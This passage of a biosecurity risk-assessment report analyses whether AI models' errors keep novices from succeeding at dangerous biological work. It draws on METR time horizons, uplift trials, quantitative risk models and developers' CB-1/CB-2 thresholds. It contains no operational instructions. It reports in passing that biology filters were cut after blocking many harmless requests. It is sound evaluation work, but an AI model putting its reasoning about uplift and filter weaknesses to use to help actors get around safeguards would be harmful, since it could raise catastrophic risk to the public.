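METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. An agent can test its work within seconds and undo a mistake without loss, whereas a person building a balance may need a weekend to find out that it doesn't work. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

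The speed of feedback also affects how models improve. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes much of developers' progress in coding and mathematics to rewarding models for answers that software can check. This method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. In METR's latest tests, models also had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

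Even in software, AI performs worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete OpenAI's own research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

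Those gains are close to what one halving of the error rate predicts. Halving it should raise each success rate to its square root, taking 23% to 48% and 13% to 36%. Error rates inside OpenAI would then be halving about every seven and a half months, much more slowly than METR's doubling time implies, and the novice's lag would be about 15 months. The match may be partly luck, because staff could have given the agents different work in October. The agents also succeeded at 35% of the longer tasks, while the formula predicts 21% (46% squared) from their success rate on the shorter ones.

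*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that models do far worse on real work than on benchmarks. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives the leading models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam finds that this is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's own work, which would make the real horizon about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough, because the 26.7 hours comes from models' scores on a different index, not from METR's measurements. Some of the real tasks may also be impossible as stated, and models would fail those whatever their length. Still, a horizon measured on tidy tasks is clearly a poor guide to messy ones, and physical work is messier than programming.

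METR's horizons could also underestimate how useful a model is to a novice. An agent has to work alone for hours, but a chatbot only has to answer the next question, often about a procedure that others have already described. AISI found that a model first beat human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments in mid-2024, and that every leading model it tested could do so by late 2025. The experts scored 44% and the best models roughly 83%. At that time, METR's best 50% horizon was still only a few hours. Software horizons therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on the quality of a model's advice on physical work.

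### Whether images and robots reduce execution errors

Better text can prevent some execution errors, but it can't give a builder hands-on practice. In the table of experts and novices, a novice whose model gives wrong advice on 1% of steps succeeds 15% of the time. Eliminating those advice errors would raise the success rate to 22%. Halving the novice's execution errors instead, from 3% to 1.5% of steps, would raise it to 31%. Once the advice is good, tools that help people carry it out matter more than further improvements in the advice.

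One such tool is a model that can interpret photographs. AISI wrote questions that combine text and images, based on problems a beginner would meet when following a laboratory protocol. For a long time models gave much worse answers than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory would have. In mid-2025 they passed the experts, who scored between 42% and 64% depending on the task.

This is good evidence that models can interpret such images, but the test graded answers, not what people did with them. The Active Site trial doesn't help much either, because many participants never uploaded an image. A photograph would also mainly help someone notice an error after making it, though this can be as valuable as preventing the error if there is still time to correct it. But a photograph of a balance would show that the beam was crooked, not how hard the builder had turned a screw.

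Robots could do all the physical work in place of the person. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a robot that carried out a routine, harmless laboratory procedure from plain-English instructions. The robot and human scientists each ran a standard and an improved version of the procedure. The improved version outperformed the standard one by a factor of 2.39 when humans ran it and 2.13 when the robot did, so the robot achieved 89% of the human improvement. However, the robot's total output was about a tenth of the humans'.

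The robot's results were good enough to show which version worked better, but they fell short of a trained person's. How much this matters depends on the procedure, since a tenth of the normal output might be enough for one purpose and useless for another. Specialist companies also built the system and tuned it for this kind of procedure. It shows that automation can take over some skilled handling in a well-equipped laboratory, but not that a beginner could set up such a robot or apply it to something else.

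In the main part of the same project, GPT-5 suggested changes, trained scientists tried them in the laboratory, and the model used the results to make new suggestions. After several rounds, the procedure was 79 times as efficient. A model can evidently learn from physical results when skilled people produce them. But when the scientists retested the eight changes that had looked best, many had smaller effects than before. A beginner's mistakes would add to that noise and make it harder to tell a real improvement from a lucky result.

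However good its answers are, a model can't practise a movement for the user, supply missing equipment, make a slow process run faster or react to a problem that the user hasn't noticed or reported. Robots may eventually change the first of these limits, as even the sceptics Olvera interviewed expect.

### Whether the hardest errors will remain

All the projections assume that every step improves at the same rate. A reasonable objection is that the easy errors disappear first. The average error rate could then keep falling while a few hard steps keep the chance of success low.

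Suppose a procedure has 48 ordinary steps, on which the model's advice is wrong 5% of the time, and two hard steps, on which it is wrong 70% of the time. If the novice follows the advice perfectly but can't recover from errors in it, the chance of success is 0.8%. If the error rate falls by three quarters on the ordinary steps and stays the same on the hard ones, the chance of success rises to 5%. Even with no errors on the ordinary steps, it would be 9%, because the advice on both hard steps is right only 9% of the time.

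Some evidence suggests that models' abilities are this uneven. OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. GPT-5 always failed at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so trying again would not have helped. The errors left in Anthropic's protocol-writing trials may also have clustered at the same few points.

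But later models may avoid errors that an earlier model always made. GPT-5 never completed a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. With an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, the early version of Mythos Preview should succeed at more than 80% of such tasks on average. To reach that rate, it must succeed, at least sometimes, at two fifths or more of the tasks that GPT-5 never completed. This estimate is uncertain because the confidence interval for the horizon goes down to 1.6 hours. Rodriguez and colleagues also found, in laboratory work, that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that 2025 models made.

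The objection is stronger for execution errors, because better advice helps least with the steps that depend most on practised skill. For advice errors, it is a reason to expect sudden changes more than a lasting limit. In the example, a model that became as reliable on the two hard steps as on the other 48 would raise the chance of success from 5% to 53%. That jump would be hard to predict from the average error rate, so evaluators need to track privately which steps each new model still gets wrong.

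## Going from one user's odds to a risk decision

Developers and governments have to consider the risk from everyone who might use a model, and a low chance of success per person doesn't mean the total risk is low. The expected number of successes is the number of people who try multiplied by each person's chance of success. Ten people with a 10% chance each produce one expected success, and so do 10,000 people with a 0.01% chance each. In both cases the chance of at least one success is about 64%.

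If the number of people who try stays the same, doubling each person's chance of success doubles the expected number of successes, however low the chance was. A model might also persuade more people to try by making a project look feasible. If it doubled the number who try and tripled each one's chance, expected successes would rise sixfold, even if nearly everyone still failed. But if only one person tries every ten years, a 10% chance of success means one success a century on average.

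### Whether to worry about many weak actors or a few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, use a simple model of this kind to ask whether the greater biological risk comes from the many people with few resources or the few with many. Every actor in the model must pass a chain of steps, which *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarizes as a harmful or misguided intention, an idea, a laboratory product, and a release.

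Sandberg and Nelson assume an actor must pass *N* independent steps. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, so it is close to zero for the weakest actors, close to one for the strongest, and climbs steeply in between. Power follows a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare.

An invented example shows how these assumptions interact. Suppose there are 10,000 weak actors who pass each step 10% of the time, 100 moderate actors who pass 50% of the time, and one strong actor who passes 90% of the time. The expected successes in each group are:

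| Steps in the chain | 10,000 weak actors | 100 moderate actors | One strong actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.3 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.0001 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 12 | Almost none | 0.02 | 0.28 |

Weak actors account for most successes in the two-step chain, and the single strong actor accounts for most in the twelve-step chain. Sandberg and Nelson similarly find that a highly capable actor would probably be responsible for an event at the end of a long chain, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the chain gets shorter, weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as the likely source.

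That result is about who would be responsible if an event happened, not how likely an event is. In the example, long chains also make success much rarer overall.

An AI model could shorten the chain by doing a whole step for the user, or it could improve the user's chance at each step. Suppose it multiplies everyone's odds of passing a step by 2.25. Weak actors would then pass each step 20% of the time, moderate actors 69% and the strong actor 95%. In the four-step chain, expected successes would rise from 1 to 16 among weak actors, from 6 to 23 among moderate actors, and from 0.66 to 0.82 for the strong one. The weak group has the largest relative gain, but the moderate group gains slightly more successes. If weak actors also catch fewer of the model's errors, that difference would be larger.

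When steps differ in difficulty, Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest one is the main limit. An actor's chance of completing the chain cannot exceed their chance of passing that step. If only one weak actor in a million could pass it, 10,000 weak actors would have at most 0.01 expected successes between them, even with perfect help on every other step.

Montague, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that there is such a step for newly designed biological agents. Their developers would have to find out how an agent behaves outside the laboratory, which depends mostly on an environment that nobody can fully measure, and repeat those expensive tests after every change. Montague estimates that this is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps, which would rule out individuals and very small groups. Montague thinks AI wouldn't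 help them because they lack real-world data, not understanding or computing power, and concludes that governments should concentrate on detecting large programmes instead of restricting many people's access to tools.

If the gap is anywhere near that size, model error hardly matters for novices who want to make something new, because they would fail even with perfect advice. But Montague argues for the gap without measuring it. For existing agents, Montague instead argues that defenders already know a lot about them, which would limit the damage, but doesn't estimate by how much. The most relevant question for novices is whether AI helps them make known weapons, so the reply leaves much of the concern about novices in place.

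Montague also overstates the disagreement by saying that Sandberg and Nelson think weak actors make up most of the danger. In their abstract, they claim this only for shorter chains. Both sides accept that one very hard step would change the answer, and they differ mainly on whether such a step exists.

### Putting technical success into an estimate of total risk

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) argues that existing tests can measure a model's knowledge and the uplift it gives, but that a safety argument also needs measures tied to real-world risk. The most detailed attempt to connect test results to that risk is *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), from GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance. It estimates the risk that an individual or very small group deliberately causes an epidemic.

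The estimate combines six quantities for people with different levels of training:

- the number of people in the group
- the share who could do the technical work in a laboratory
- a factor for operational success, which covers everything outside the laboratory
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Model error mainly affects the share who could do the technical work. Because the estimate multiplies the quantities together, halving that share halves the risk from the group.

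Righetti compares a baseline with a future in which AI passes two tests. In a randomized trial, access to AI would have to enable an extra ten in every hundred people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to do the laboratory work. An expert panel would also have to judge AI-assisted attack plans "satisfactory". These are Righetti's central assumptions:

| Group | Number of people | Could do the laboratory work: baseline | With AI | Would try each year: baseline | With AI |
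|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 per million | 0.3 per million |
| People with science or technical bachelor's degrees | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 per million | 0.02 per million |

The total risk can rise sevenfold even if most novices still fail with AI. In the AI scenario, 89% of the science and technical graduates still couldn't do the laboratory work, but the estimated chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

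The table also shows a shift like the one in Sandberg and Nelson's model. Multiplying across each row gives the number of technically able people who would try each year, before allowing for operational success. PhD biologists make up about half of them in the baseline but only a tenth in the AI scenario, where graduates make up about 70%.

That number rises elevenfold, but about half of the increase comes from the assumption that AI doubles the share of people outside the PhD group who try. If AI changed only people's ability, the number would rise about sixfold. A laboratory trial could test the assumption about ability, but not the one about how many people would try.

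### How uncertain the estimate is

Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.02% to 1.4% in the baseline and 0.15% to 13% in the AI scenario. Within each scenario, the top of the range is at least 70 times the bottom, whereas the central estimate in the AI scenario is seven times that in the baseline. The relative increase is probably more certain than the chance in either scenario, because both chances depend on many of the same uncertain quantities.

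The share of people who would try is especially hard to estimate. Attacks of this kind have been too rare for anyone to tell from the record whether one person in a hundred million would try or three. Righetti relies on case studies, comparisons with other rare events, interviews and forecasts. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own figures, and their median estimate was a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. This is some reassurance that Righetti's estimate isn't an outlier, but the reviewers had read his analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be.

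The estimate also leaves out states and other kinds of weapon, and it assumes that nobody adds new safeguards. If AI also helped people identify new dangerous viruses, Righetti's central figure would rise to 50,000 expected deaths a year.

The models in the Active Site trial don't appear to have produced the ten-point rise in Righetti's scenario. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates between the two groups is roughly −10 to +7 percentage points, although the trial's tasks and participants don't exactly match those in the scenario. A much smaller gain could still matter. If AI raised the share of able graduates from 1% to 2%, their number would rise from 200,000 to 400,000. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that rise would need about 2,300 people in each group, roughly thirty times as many as Active Site had.

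### Why Anthropic treats its models as able to help novices

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known types of weapon and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

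In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it said it was hard to be fully confident either way. It did so mainly because Opus 5 is broadly more capable than earlier models it already treated this way, such as Sonnet 4.6. By September Anthropic was more direct, judging that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities.

The CB-1 threshold requires significant help, not a complete and correct plan, so crossing it is compatible with the company's own trial, in which plans written with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 fatal errors. According to the summary in *CB Threat Models*, the model had probably crossed CB-1, partly because its specific, usable information saves even experts substantial time. Saving experts time is good evidence that the model is useful, but weaker evidence of how much it helps people with only basic training, who may be less able to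 use the same information.

The better argument for Anthropic's decision is that one possible mistake is much worse than the other. Adding safeguards to a model that couldn't have helped would inconvenience legitimate users, but many people might die if the company left them off a model that could have. Righetti's central estimate is that crossing the thresholds in the AI scenario would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Even a 10% chance that a model had crossed them would mean 1,200 expected deaths a year, so a developer shouldn't wait until it is sure before adding safeguards.

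The safeguards include automated filters that check conversations as they happen, controls on who may bypass the filters, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and protection against model theft. With these in place, Anthropic considers the remaining risk "low but still not negligible". Its case for releasing models that might help with known weapons therefore depends on the safeguards rather than the models' mistakes.

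This approach has drawbacks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. It continued to bar sensitive work in virology and toxicology. Precaution can also reduce the evidence available. Anthropic says that exactly where a threshold sits matters less once the safeguards are in place, and that it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. Skipping them is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it leaves outsiders with less information about whether errors still hold novices back.

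### Where model error still supports the safety case

For new weapons, Anthropic still relies on its models falling short of the CB-2 threshold, but in June 2026 it called its decision that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic also updated the threshold that summer, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so outsiders need to check which version a judgment refers to.

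The latest evidence comes from the system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its account of an exercise in which people had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two research scenarios. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that is only superficially relevant and overrating how new an idea is.

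But the model also saved a lot of work. Graders estimated that its users' submissions would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for submissions written with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of the 16 in the other thought the task would have been impossible in the time available without the model. The model looks very helpful when measured by time saved, but the feasibility scores suggest that its users are still far from a workable result. Feasibility is the more direct measure for a decision about catastrophic harm, though someone who saves two weeks on each draft also has time to write more drafts.

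Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably doesn't reach CB-2 but criticizes how Anthropic decides. The company gathers many results and makes an overall judgment without saying what score would have led to the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would give advance warning if someone suddenly found a way around the models' weaknesses.

The first criticism is hard to answer, because a low score can't show that a model is safely below the threshold if no result would count as crossing it. Anthropic set a level for fatal errors in its earlier protocol trial, so it could do something similar here. The second criticism applies to almost any test of current models, though a published trigger would at least make a sudden change easier to recognise.

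### Comparable thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other leading developers have also defined thresholds by the help a model gives to people with limited skill or resources. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a "High" level for biological and chemical capability. Google DeepMind's framework that year included a first level of uplift for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both are worded much like CB-1:

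| Threshold | Who the user is | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI, High (2025) | Someone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningfully help them create known threats |
| Google DeepMind, first uplift level (2025) | Someone with few resources | Significantly help them, so that they are much more able to cause mass casualties |
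| Righetti's proposal | Someone with a science or technical bachelor's degree | Enable ten more in every hundred to do the laboratory work, and help produce satisfactory attack plans |

Only Righetti's proposal specifies a success rate. Words such as "significantly" and "meaningfully" let a company use its judgment, but two companies could reach different conclusions from the same trial without either breaking its own rules. A number leaves no room for judgment, so a model that enabled nine more graduates in every hundred would fall short of the threshold even though it added nearly as much risk as one that met it.

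Like Anthropic, OpenAI has applied safeguards while still uncertain whether novices would succeed. Righetti quotes its 2025 warning that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. In July that year, OpenAI applied the safeguards for its High level to ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

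### What to ask before relying on model error

An assessor who hears that a model makes too many mistakes to help a novice should first ask which model the evidence is about, and the name alone isn't enough to tell. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. A test of Fable might therefore measure its filters more than its knowledge. The assessor also needs to know whether the model had its usual tools, and whether the developer tested it directly or inferred its ability from an older model.

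In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of worrying biological research with Claude. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, the users in all five were scientists, which is a reason not to assess novices alone. The cases don't show that novices rarely try, because a scientist's detailed request may be easier to recognise as worrying than a beginner's vague one. It is most useful to test the people whose use of AI could add most to the total risk. Righetti estimates that these are science and technical graduates, not complete beginners or experienced biologists.

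An assessor also has to convert the chance that one attempt succeeds into the expected number of people who succeed. This means estimating each person's chance over repeated attempts, which add less if the same misunderstanding spoils all of them, and then multiplying by the number of people who might try. If nobody can estimate that number, it is more honest to give the result for several possible values than to report only the chance per person.

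A low score can mean very different things depending on what the researchers scored. Neither a count of fatal errors in a first draft nor a completion rate shows how often users would correct their mistakes if they continued. If the researchers scored separate tasks, the assessor should ask whether anyone had to use the product of one task in the next. It also helps to know whether all users made the same errors, because a single better model could remove them.

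Finally, the assessor should ask how long the result will hold. Suppose a trial finds a 0.1% chance of success per attempt and the assessor is willing to accept 1%, which leaves a tenfold margin. If advice errors cause all the failures and compound over many steps, the chance reaches 1% once the error rate falls by a third. That would take about eleven weeks if error rates halve as fast as METR's time horizons double, and a little over four months at the slower pace estimated from OpenAI's internal tasks. The margin would last longer if execution errors caused most of the failures. The assessor can't tell which kind of error causes most failures without a comparison group that receives instructions checked by an expert.
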